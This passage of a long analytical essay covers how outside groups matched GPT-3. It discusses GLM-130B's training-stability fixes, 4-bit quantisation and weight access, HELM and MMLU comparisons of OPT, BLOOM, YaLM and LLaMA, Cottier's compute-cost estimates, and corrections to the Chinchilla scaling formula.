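which is within 1% of GPT-3's training compute. Zeng and colleagues report that the GPUs achieved 32.5% of their peak speed, counting only useful work. An A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second, so the run needed

3.12 × 10²³ / (768 × 0.325 × 312 × 10¹²) = 4.0 million seconds,

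or 46 days. They also give a utilisation of 43.3%, which includes the repeated forward pass. The ratio between the two percentages is almost exactly 8 to 6, as it should be.

The run lasted 58 days, so the group lost about 12 days, probably largely because hardware failures stopped training many times. Over the whole run, each GPU averaged 81 TFLOP/s of useful work, compared with 66 in Meta's run and 99 in BigScience's.

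### The search for stability

The group had more than 30 failed trials at about this scale before it found a design that trained reliably. Many of the problems came from fp16's narrow range. The A100 also supported bfloat16, but the group used fp16 because many other chips did not support bfloat16 and it wanted its methods to work on those too. Bfloat16 also took about 15% more memory in the group's tests.

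Two quantities in the network tended to exceed fp16's limit of about 65,500. One was the running total that passes from layer to layer. Each layer adds a result f(x) to its input x. GPT-3 and most other large models normalise only the copy of x that goes into f, so the total can keep growing through the layers. Normalising after the addition keeps the total within bounds, but the simplest way of doing this also made training diverge after several thousand steps.

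The group then tried DeepNorm, a method that other researchers had only just published. It computes

LayerNorm(αx + f(x)), with α = √(2N),

where N is the number of layers. For 70 layers, α is 11.8. DeepNorm also divides many of the starting weights inside f by the same factor. Each layer therefore changes its input only slightly at first, which helps to keep the early updates small. In a comparison at full size, a model with another arrangement, Sandwich-LN, diverged after about 2,500 steps, while the one with DeepNorm remained stable.

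DeepNorm was not enough by itself, because the attention scores, which measure how relevant one token is to another, also grew too large. A step called softmax turns these scores into proportions by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score. Even e¹² is about 163,000, far more than fp16 can hold. Subtracting the largest score first avoids such large values, but the version of this that the group tried was slow and did not stop the divergence. After several weeks, the group found that calculating only the softmax in 32-bit numbers made training much more stable and barely slowed it. The group's timeline dates this discovery to "2022.5-6", so the group was apparently still settling the design around the time the final run began.

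The remaining spikes in the loss usually came a few steps after a jump in the gradients of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Early in training, these gradients were often orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. The group reduced them by replacing each embedding E with

αE + (1 − α) × constant copy of E.

This α is unrelated to DeepNorm's. The two parts add up to E, so the model's predictions do not change. But the software treats the copy as fixed when computing gradients, so only the fraction α of the gradient reaches the embedding layer. With α set to 0.1, most of the spikes disappeared. In one small comparison, a model without this change diverged at around 5,000 steps.

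It is not obvious why this works. The optimiser, a variant of Adam, already adjusts for the usual size of each weight's gradients, so multiplying every embedding gradient by 0.1 should have almost no direct effect on the updates. The benefit may come from gradient clipping, which scales all the gradients down together when their combined norm exceeds a limit. That limit was 1.0 in the final run, and in some trials the norm of the embedding gradients alone had exceeded 170. A surge in the embedding layer could therefore have greatly shrunk every other layer's gradients for that step.

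Meta had handled divergence by repeatedly adjusting the learning rate by hand, and BigScience had added a normalisation step that lowered accuracy. The Tsinghua group's loss diverged only three times in the final run, all late in training. Zeng and colleagues write that it helped each time to shrink the embedding gradients further. According to their timeline, however, they reduced α, the factor that scales these gradients, from 1 to 0.1 after spikes later in training, which would mean that the run started without any shrinking. If so, more of the early stability was due to DeepNorm and the 32-bit softmax.

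### How the group rated its model

The Tsinghua group trained GLM-130B to fill in stretches of text that it had removed, whereas GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token. In 30% of the sequences, the group removed short stretches that averaged three tokens and made up 15% of the text. In the rest, it removed everything after a random point, which is closer to GPT-3's training. In both cases, the model could read the remaining text in both directions, so later words could influence how it interpreted earlier ones.

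The English text came from EleutherAI's Pile and the Chinese text mostly from the WuDaoCorpora collection. The group also took 5% of the tokens from 74 existing datasets of language tasks, which it presented as instructions with answers. GPT-3's training included no comparable data.

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, zero-shot (%) | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| MMLU, five examples (%) | 44.8 | 43.9 |
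| BIG-bench-lite (24 varied tasks), zero-shot | 13.31 | 4.35 |
| BIG-bench-lite, one example | 14.91 | 11.34 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 15.12 | 13.18 |
| Predicting text from the Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.634 | 0.742 |

Zeng and colleagues give GLM-130B's lead over GPT-3 on LAMBADA as 5.0 points, but the scores are only 4.0 apart. The project's current GitHub page, zai-org's *GLM-130B*, has the correct figure. The lead seems to depend on reading in both directions, since GLM-130B did about as well as GPT-3 when the group made it read only from left to right. The lead still helps anyone using the model, but it does not show that GLM-130B learned more from its training text.

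GLM-130B's lead of 0.9 points over GPT-3 on MMLU is small, especially since EleutherAI had found that scoring the answers differently could change a model's result by far more. GLM-130B reached GPT-3's score after about 300 billion tokens and was still improving when the group's time on the cluster ran out.

On BIG-bench-lite, GLM-130B's lead shrinks from 9 points with no examples to 2 points with three. The instruction data may partly explain this, because it trained the model to answer without examples.

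The comparison on the Pile favours GLM-130B because the group had trained it on other text from the same collection. GPT-3 was better at predicting the Pile's ordinary web pages, scoring 0.698 bits per byte compared with GLM-130B's 0.771. Some of GLM-130B's largest advantages were on mathematics problems and arXiv papers, and GPT-3 had probably been trained on fewer of these.

For nearly half the run, the group's instruction data mistakenly included datasets that their compilers had reserved for testing models on unfamiliar tasks. The group corrected the mix, but the model seemed to retain what it had learned from them, so the group warned users not to test it on those datasets. It also left them out of its own zero-shot and few-shot comparisons.

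In an experiment with a 10-billion-parameter model, Zeng and colleagues attributed 73% of the improvement on LAMBADA and 90% of that on MMLU to the blank-filling method. The instruction data made results worse on some other tests. If GLM-130B behaved the same way, the instruction data is unlikely to explain most of its lead on LAMBADA or MMLU.

The group described GLM-130B more cautiously on its early GitHub page than in the paper, saying it performed "comparably to GPT-3 175B in English", although the page already listed the same LAMBADA and MMLU scores. The results were more decisive in Chinese, where GLM-130B beat Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model with twice as many parameters, on all twelve zero-shot tests the group reported.

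### Running it on consumer GPUs

On 24 August 2022, the group published a version of GLM-130B that could run on four RTX 3090s, graphics cards sold mainly for gaming, with a combined 96 gigabytes of memory. This version stored most of the weights as 4-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers, which reduced the memory they needed from 260 gigabytes to about 70. On the four cards, it took about eight seconds to generate 128 tokens.

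The method divides each row of a weight matrix by a scale factor,

s = largest absolute value in the row / 7,

and rounds the results to whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a row is 0.7, then s is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 2. The software multiplies by s to recover an approximate weight, here 0.2, when it needs it. A single unusually large weight makes s larger and the rounding coarser for the whole row.

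GLM-130B had few outliers in its weights. Its LAMBADA score fell only from 80.2% to 79.5% with 4-bit weights, and its MMLU score barely changed. BLOOM's weights were more widely spread, and its LAMBADA score fell from 64.4% to 48.3% even with the best 4-bit method the group tried.

### Whether the weights were public

Tsinghua KEG called the weights "publicly available" on GitHub in its announcement, *GLM-130B*. When Cottier checked on 13 October 2022, he found an application form that looked much like Meta's for OPT-175B. The form was still there in March 2025, when ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, saved a copy of the GitHub page. Both download links in that copy lead to a Google form. Zeng and colleagues also describe "granting model weight to applicants" who had agreed to the licence.

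The weights were therefore available on application from August 2022, and there is no evidence that the group later made them freely downloadable. It is unclear whether the group reviewed each application or sent a link to everyone who accepted the terms. In the second case, access would have been nearly as easy as for BLOOM. According to slides from Tsinghua KEG, more than 1,000 institutions in 69 countries asked to use the model.

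*The GLM-130B License* is more restrictive than BLOOM's. It allows only non-commercial research and lets the GLM-130B Model Team revoke permission. Even so, Cottier thought GLM-130B came very close to meeting his stricter standard of a freely downloadable model indisputably better than GPT-3. He did not count it because users had to apply for the weights.

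## Whether the open models performed as well as GPT-3

In the broadest independent comparison made in 2022, OPT-175B did about as well as the original GPT-3, and BLOOM did slightly worse. GPT-NeoX-20B did worse still, as did YaLM-100B, which the Russian company Yandex published in June 2022. None matched the improved models that OpenAI was by then selling under similar names. The lag is therefore about two years when measured against the GPT-3 of 2020, and longer when measured against OpenAI's 2022 models.

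### Stanford's common test

Until late 2022, most comparisons relied on scores that developers had measured themselves, each using its own prompts. Some models had hardly any scores. Stanford CRFM's announcement *Language Models are Changing AI* (17 November 2022) noted that Yandex had published essentially no results for YaLM-100B.

The announcement introduced HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The 16 core tests were all in English. Nine covered question answering, two ranking search results, two summarising, and one each judging film reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting miscellaneous texts. Before HELM, the average model had results on 18% of these tests, which Liang and colleagues raised to 96%.

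The researchers gave every model the same plainly worded prompts, with five worked examples wherever five would fit. They used up to 1,000 questions per test and ran each test three times with different examples. Testing the open models took about 19,500 GPU-hours. They left out Gopher and PaLM because they had no access to them.

Liang and colleagues ranked the models by win rate. They compared each model with every other model on every core test and calculated the share of comparisons in which it was more accurate. A model that won half its comparisons would score 0.5. The measure ignores margins, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 30 points.

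### Where the models came out

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, won more than 90% of its comparisons. Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model came second, and a 52-billion-parameter model from the AI company Anthropic came third. The next five places went to the original GPT-3 (davinci in OpenAI's API), Meta's OPT-175B, the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, GLM-130B and a model from the Canadian company Cohere. BLOOM and Jurassic-1-Jumbo took the last two places in the top ten.

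OPT-175B was the most accurate open model. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, who built BLOOM, interpreted the HELM results as showing that BLOOM performed about as well as the original davinci and worse than OPT. By that interpretation, OPT-175B did at least as well as davinci, the model it was meant to replicate. It also beat davinci on one of HELM's additional tests, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles in ordinary English. OPT-175B solved 29.4% of them, and the only text model that solved more was text-davinci-002, with 65.1%.

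GPT-NeoX-20B finished outside the top ten, which is consistent with EleutherAI's own tests. GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM were among the best models at predicting text, but Liang and colleagues found that this ability was a poor guide to accuracy on the other tests. The training data for some models, including GPT-NeoX-20B, also included the Pile, one of the text collections used to measure this ability.

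YaLM-100B won less than a quarter of its comparisons, possibly because much of its training text was Russian. Hugging Face's *YaLM 100B* page reports that Yandex trained it for 65 days on 800 A100 GPUs, using 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text. That is a large amount of hardware. Even if each GPU had averaged only 22 TFLOP/s of useful work, 7% of an A100's peak speed, the total would have been

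800 × 65 × 86,400 × 22 × 10¹² = 9.9 × 10²² FLOP,

almost exactly Cottier's threshold for a "GPT-3-like" model. YaLM-100B therefore probably passed the threshold, although Cottier does not include it among his 13 GPT-3-like models.

### How far to trust the ranking

The order of the models in the middle of the ranking is uncertain because scores depended so much on the prompts. Davinci's scores varied especially widely. On a test of answering questions from a supplied passage, it scored 0.376 out of 1 with one set of examples, 0.611 with another and 0.636 with a third.

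The format of a multiple-choice question could matter even more. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when Liang and colleagues put each possible answer in a separate prompt without examples. It scored 30.2% when they listed all the answers together and added five examples, while guessing would give 25%. The reference score for GPT-3 varies too. OpenAI had reported 78.9%, while EleutherAI measured 59.2% for DaVinci with its own software. Comparing OPT's best score with EleutherAI's figure for GPT-3 would give OPT a misleading 20-point lead.

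GLM-130B's place is less certain than the others'. Liang and colleagues left GLM-130B and YaLM-100B out of HellaSwag and one of the search tests because those tests require the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which they could not obtain from either model. They also tested davinci through OpenAI's API and had to assume that OpenAI did not change the model in the meantime.

OPT-175B was weaker on some tasks than its overall rank suggests. Its accuracy at detecting toxic comments was only 50.1%, about the same as random guessing. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, another open model scored about ten points higher.

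### Scores on MMLU

A second comparison comes from Meta's paper on LLaMA, a family of models it published in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, list MMLU scores for models given five examples:

| Model | Parameters | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25.0 |
| OPT-30B | 30 billion | 26.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 33.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9 |
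| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 46.9 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 60.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 63.4 |

GPT-NeoX-20B beat random guessing by less than half as much as GPT-3 did. Most of the difference was outside the sciences. In science and mathematics, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 34.9% to GPT-3's 36.7%, but in the humanities it scored 29.8% to GPT-3's 40.8%.

These figures are less uniform than HELM's because Touvron and colleagues took many of them from other developers' papers. The table also has no score for BLOOM or the full OPT-175B, and OPT-30B's score, barely better than guessing, doesn't show how a model almost six times as large would do. The table supports the view that GLM-130B performed about as well as the GPT-3 of 2020, since a lead of 0.9 points is too small to show which was better.

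### The GPT-3 of 2020 and the GPT-3 on sale in 2022

By 2022, "GPT-3" could mean either the original davinci, which OpenAI still offered, or the newer text-davinci-002, which had gone through instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a finished language model to carry out requests, often using people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI did not disclose the newer model's size or training data.

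OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for both davinci and text-davinci-002. Liang and colleagues put the cost of testing davinci at $8,440 for 422 million tokens and that of text-davinci-002 at $9,337 for 467 million. Customers had little reason to choose the older davinci, so someone who used "GPT-3" in 2022 and then tried OPT-175B may well have been comparing OPT with text-davinci-002.

The difference between OpenAI's two models was large. Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model on all nine of HELM's core question-answering tests. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 62.0%, and the next best model scored 36.2%. It solved 35.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, while davinci and every open model solved no more than 16%. The only other model to solve more than 16% was a related OpenAI model for writing code.

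Anthropic's model was also instruction-tuned, and it finished third in HELM with less than a third of GPT-3's parameters. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning was an efficient way to improve accuracy. An outside group that matched the 2020 GPT-3 exactly but skipped this stage could still be far behind OpenAI.

But anyone who has a model's weights can add instruction tuning later. OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned version of OPT-30B, scored 43.2% on MMLU, 17 points more than OPT-30B and almost as much as GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues raised LLaMA-65B's score from 63.4% to 68.9% with brief instruction tuning, but that was still below the 77.4% they list for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. By this stricter standard, open developers had not caught up in February 2023, 33 months after the GPT-3 paper.

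### Cottier's change of mind about OPT-175B

Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. On the 14 tests for which he had scores for both models, he found OPT about 2% less accurate on average, which only just met his limit of 2%. He admitted that the limit was somewhat arbitrary. He had chosen it partly on intuition and partly because Meta's paper called the models' performance "comparable", so his test was not fully independent of that claim.

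Readers of Cottier's study objected that OPT-175B was notably worse than GPT-3 at useful tasks. If so, nobody had replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, and the model was harder to copy than his dates suggested. One reader suggested that these critics might be changing the standard for replication, because the GPT-3 of 2022 was very different from the GPT-3 of 2020.

Cottier thought this was probably not a significant problem. He pointed out that Meta had compared OPT mainly with the scores in OpenAI's 2020 paper, so the shortfall he had calculated was relative to the original model. He also said that he had held on to his report for several months and missed evidence that should have changed his view. If he were starting again, he wrote, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. In a note added on 23 January 2023, he went further and called OPT-175B "very likely to have significantly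 worse capability overall", and he thought the same was true of BLOOM.

Cottier's reply explains the 2% shortfall but not the larger gap that his readers described. The readers cited no test results, and some may have formed their impressions from using OpenAI's newer models. In HELM, which included both davinci and text-davinci-002, the large gap is between OPT-175B and text-davinci-002. HELM's ranking fits Cottier's first judgement better than his second, at least for performance in English.

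The readers could still be right about some uses. Meta's engineers had found that OPT-175B repeated itself and got stuck in loops, which would matter more in longer writing than in the short answers that most of HELM's core tests call for. The two standards are also easy to mix up. Cottier normally uses "GPT-3" to mean the 2020 model, but when he discusses the API he means the latest version of Davinci available.

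### LLaMA

Meta's four LLaMA models have about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the two smaller ones on a trillion tokens each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available sources. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and the extra text helped a much smaller LLaMA model match GPT-3's performance.

Touvron and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on most tests. The scores below are percentages, and the prompts contained no examples unless noted in the table.

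| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 |
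| RACE, middle school (reading) | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 29.9 | 31.9 |
| MMLU, five examples | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| TruthfulQA (share of answers that are true) | 28 | 47 |

LLaMA-13B beats GPT-3 on ten of the twelve tests, but seven of those leads are about three points or less. On the first seven tests in the table, its average is 3.7 points higher than GPT-3's, and BoolQ accounts for about two-thirds of that difference. Touvron and colleagues leave GPT-3 out of their results for TriviaQA, where LLaMA-13B scored 64.0% with 64 examples. OpenAI reported 71.2% for GPT-3, although the two figures may not cover the same questions.

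Meta measured all of LLaMA's scores itself, and small leads could disappear with different prompts. LLaMA-65B's lead is much less doubtful because it beats GPT-3 on all twelve tests, by 19.5 points on MMLU and 10 on Natural Questions. Its 73.0% on TriviaQA is also higher than OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.

By the 6ND rule, LLaMA-13B took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, a quarter of GPT-3's compute and less than Cottier's threshold. It can run on a single V100 GPU, so a researcher who obtained the weights did not need a cluster to use them. Touvron and colleagues describe the models as released "to the research community" in their abstract and "released openly" in their conclusion.

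### Six possible finishing lines

Each lag in the table is the time from the GPT-3 paper to the release of the model's weights to outsiders, rounded to the nearest month. The performance column compares each model with the 2020 version of GPT-3.

Euronews (2022) reported YaLM-100B's release on 23 June. Yandex claimed that no larger GPT-like model was available under a licence that allowed commercial use. The larger BLOOM was released less than three weeks later. Liang and colleagues class OPT-175B and GLM-130B as open, but people had to apply for the weights of both.

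| Model | Date | Lag (months) | GPT-3's size? | At least 10²³ FLOP? | Performance | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 | No | No | Worse | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | Yes | Yes | About equal in HELM; worse in Cottier's later view | On application |
| YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 25 | No | Probably | Worse in English | Anyone |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 | Yes | Yes | About equal in HELM; worse in Cottier's later view | Anyone |
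| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 26 | No | Yes | About equal, possibly better | On application |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 33 | No | 33B and 65B only | 13B slightly better, 65B clearly better | Research community |

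## How compute, data and engineering set the pace

To match GPT-3, a group needed hundreds of GPUs for weeks, engineers who could keep them working together, and several hundred billion tokens of text. In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and engineering expertise as the second, and does not consider data a significant one. His ranking fits the groups that had to borrow their hardware, but it fits Meta less well, because Meta could have paid for the chips much earlier and did not form its team until 15 months after the GPT-3 paper.

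### What the computing cost

Cottier compared GPT-3 with OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to copy it. The ranges are his 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
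| Start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The interval for GPT-3's final run is wide, but even its lower end is about twice the upper end of OPT-175B's. Cottier warns that the database behind his case studies is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses figures from Meta's logbook for OPT-175B: 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour for the cluster, which comes to $1.98 million. That is within Cottier's interval. But 793.5 hours is 33 days, the time Meta had planned for a run without interruptions, and the actual run lasted 56 days. At the same hourly rate, 56 days would have cost $3.4 million.

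Trial runs, failed attempts and testing add a lot to the cost of developing a model. In 2022 Cottier assumed, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, that they brought the total to about three times the cost of the final run, within a range of two to five. Most records of individual projects imply a lower multiple. EleutherAI's total was 1.5 times its final run, Meta put its own at roughly double, and BigScience's emissions figures imply 2.7. OpenAI's total was at least 1.14 times its final run, because the seven smaller GPT-3 models took 14% as much compute as the largest, based on figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

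In their 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 2.2, with a range of 1.2 to 4. Multiplying Cottier's cost estimates for the final training runs by 2.2 gives totals of $26 million for GPT-3 and $3.7 million for OPT-175B.

The 2024 paper also measures cost differently, counting only the value that chips lose while a developer is using them, at about 28% a year. It estimates the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 at $4 million, less than a tenth of Cottier's earlier total. This is closer to the cost for a developer that already owns the chips. An outside group without a cluster had to rent one, buy one or find a sponsor, so Cottier's earlier method, which gives a figure closer to the cost of renting the chips, describes its position better.

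### Better chips and better use of them

OPT-175B's final run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, mostly because it needed fewer GPU-hours. OpenAI used V100s, which can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second, and Cottier puts its utilisation at 21%. Meta used A100s, with a peak of 312 trillion, and reported 47%. At those speeds, 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP takes

GPT-3: 3.15 × 10²³ / (0.21 × 125 × 10¹² × 3,600) = 3.3 million GPU-hours

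OPT-175B: 3.15 × 10²³ / (0.47 × 312 × 10¹² × 3,600) = 0.6 million GPU-hours.

The newer chip accounts for a factor of 2.5 and higher utilisation for 2.2, or 5.6 together. The rest of the sevenfold fall comes from the hourly price of a GPU, which Cottier's estimates imply dropped from about $3.60 to $2.85.

Cottier first wrote that the A100 was up to six times as efficient as the V100 because it was faster and had more than twice the memory. He later added that he should have mentioned utilisation. His original explanation gives memory too much weight. More memory lets a model fit on fewer chips, which then spend less time exchanging data, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, and the utilisation figure already includes the time saved.

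Two papers on the energy use of machine learning support the figure for GPT-3. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), OpenAI trained the model on 10,000 V100s and used 405 years of V100 time, or 3.55 million GPU-hours. This equals 15 days on the whole cluster and implies a utilisation of 20%. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that OpenAI itself measured the chips' speed.

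The figure for OPT-175B is too low, because Meta's 47% seems to include the repeated forward pass. Model FLOP utilisation is a stricter measure that leaves out repeated work. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the definition from Google's PaLM paper, which divides the number of tokens the chips process per second by the number they could process at peak speed if they did only the operations the model requires. Google reported 57.8% for PaLM with repeated work counted and 46.2% without it.

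By the stricter measure, Meta's utilisation was about 35% and its run took 0.79 million GPU-hours, which matches the 793.5 hours on 992 GPUs in its logbook. Meta therefore used about 4.5 times fewer GPU-hours than OpenAI, with faster chips contributing a factor of 2.5 and higher utilisation 1.8. Nvidia had launched the A100 on 14 May 2020, two weeks before the GPT-3 paper appeared. The saving from faster chips was available from the start to anyone who could get A100s, but EleutherAI did not get its 96 until the second half of 2021.

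### Trading money for skill

Cottier also built a simple model of how far a skilled team can stretch a budget. In slightly simplified notation, the total compute budget is

B = Q × P × K × D / U.

Q is the training compute, and P is the list price of renting enough chips to do one operation at peak speed. K is the multiplier for trials, D is the share of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the utilisation. For GPT-3 on A100s at Google Cloud's prices, Q × P is about $816,000. This would be the total cost for a team that paid the list price, ran its chips at peak speed and got everything right the first time.

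A real team has to make up the difference between $816,000 and its budget through the other three terms. Dividing $816,000 by the budget gives the value that U / (K × D) must reach. Cottier worked through three cases:

| Budget | Value needed | Utilisation | Trial multiplier | Share of list price | Value reached | Who could do it, in Cottier's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 50% | 2 | 30% | 0.83 | Only top AI laboratories |
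| $3 million | 0.27 | 40% | 4 | 35% | 0.29 | A start-up with $10 million in capital and four engineers who each have a year's experience with billion-parameter models |
| $10 million | 0.08 | 30% | 5 | 63% | 0.10 | Four people with two years of such experience between them |

The 30% is Cottier's assumption for developers that own their hardware, and the 63% is what Google charged customers who committed to a year. With ten times the money, a team can waste more than half of each chip's capacity, fail several times and still finish. Cottier is 70% confident that the model is broadly right, to within a factor of two in the budget and the skill required.

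OPT-175B falls between the second and third cases. Meta's utilisation was 35% and its multiplier was about 2. Its cost of $2,500 an hour works out to $2.52 per GPU-hour, or 86% of the list price. With these values, the formula gives a total of $4 million, at the bottom of Cottier's interval for the project. But Meta owned its hardware, and 86% is far above the 30% that Cottier assumes for owners.

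The price of BLOOM's computing depends on what its €3 million grant covered. Cottier and colleagues consider the case in which the grant paid for all of BigScience's computing, which makes the final run's share $1.2 million, or $1.11 per GPU-hour (38% of the list price). If the grant paid for the final run alone, the price per GPU-hour was about the full list price.

The trial multiplier is a poor measure of skill. EleutherAI's volunteers had the lowest, 1.5, partly because of their experience. Biderman told Cottier that the team had already trained several smaller models and "largely knew what we were doing". But the team was also short of computing time for tests, and she thought it had probably been a bit lucky. BigScience used more compute on trials partly because it had more available.

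Cottier acknowledges that his model leaves out calendar time. It treats 100 GPUs for ten months as equivalent to 1,000 for one month, although a volunteer group such as EleutherAI would find it much harder to keep a run going for ten months.

### The cost of copying GPT-3's recipe

These groups wasted some of the compute they had struggled to obtain, because they followed GPT-3 in training a very large model on relatively little text. OpenAI's choice reflected the advice of Kaplan and colleagues that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI, AI21, DeepMind and Meta all trained their largest models on about 300 billion tokens.

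In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues) overturned this advice. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, regardless of how long it trained. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, and so understated what a model could learn from less text.

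To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took as much compute to train as Gopher, which has four times as many parameters, and outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. On MMLU it scored 67.5%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The DeepMind team summarised its results in a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

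L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third as the number of training tokens D grows. With the constants printed in the paper, this becomes

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the estimated error is 2.00. Of this, 1.69 is unavoidable, 0.06 comes from the model's limited size, and 0.25 comes from the limited amount of training text. About four-fifths of the avoidable error therefore comes from training on too little text.

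Cottier used the formula to find the least compute needed to match GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.00. The result was 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used, to train a model with 15 billion parameters on 1.17 trillion tokens. The formula's terms are then 1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17. He estimated that this run would cost $290,000 for a developer with its own hardware and $960,000 for one renting from a cloud provider.

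### How later corrections change the saving

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read the size, compute and loss of 240 of DeepMind's models off the coloured dots in one of its charts and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind had rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the error from limited text by about 13% for a typical dataset. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early, as its researchers later confirmed.

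A mismatch in the original paper pointed to the same problem. DeepMind had given Chinchilla 20 tokens per parameter, but its own formula recommended about 70. The corrected version,

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658,

recommends about 20. Cottier's calculation comes out differently with each set of constants:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Saving over GPT-3 |
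|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.0 times |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.6 times |

The best estimate is therefore that an efficient developer needed about three-fifths of GPT-3's compute to equal it, rather than a third. On that estimate, Cottier's cost figures for the run rise to about $530,000 and $1.75 million, and EleutherAI's cluster would have needed about 256 days rather than the 141 days implied by his original figures. His threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a "GPT-3-like" model also looks more lenient, because it is about half the compute an efficient equivalent requires.

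The figure of 1.6 could still be well off. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other constants that fit published training results at least as well as the standard method's. For models 300 times beyond the largest training run, the resulting predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Answering Cottier's question requires a shorter extrapolation. DeepMind's test models had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, so none took more than about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the corrected answer is at least four times that.

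The recommended balance between model size and training text is more secure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper could be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15%. All three lead to about 20 tokens per parameter. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found systematic errors in another of DeepMind's fitting methods, but the formula Cottier used comes from a method that largely avoids them.

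The formula also describes loss on DeepMind's own text, and two models with the same loss can score differently on benchmarks. For example, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. That is slightly worse than GPT-3's 2.01. Yet LLaMA-13B, trained with a quarter of the compute, did slightly better than GPT-3 in Meta's tests. The difference may be due to better text or a better architecture, which the formula doesn't account for.

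The Chinchilla paper came out too late to guide Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience, which had already finished or started their final training runs. The Tsinghua group had not yet chosen its model's size but wanted the model to fit on a single server. LLaMA was the first to benefit from the paper's findings among the models that outsiders eventually got.

### The software they shared

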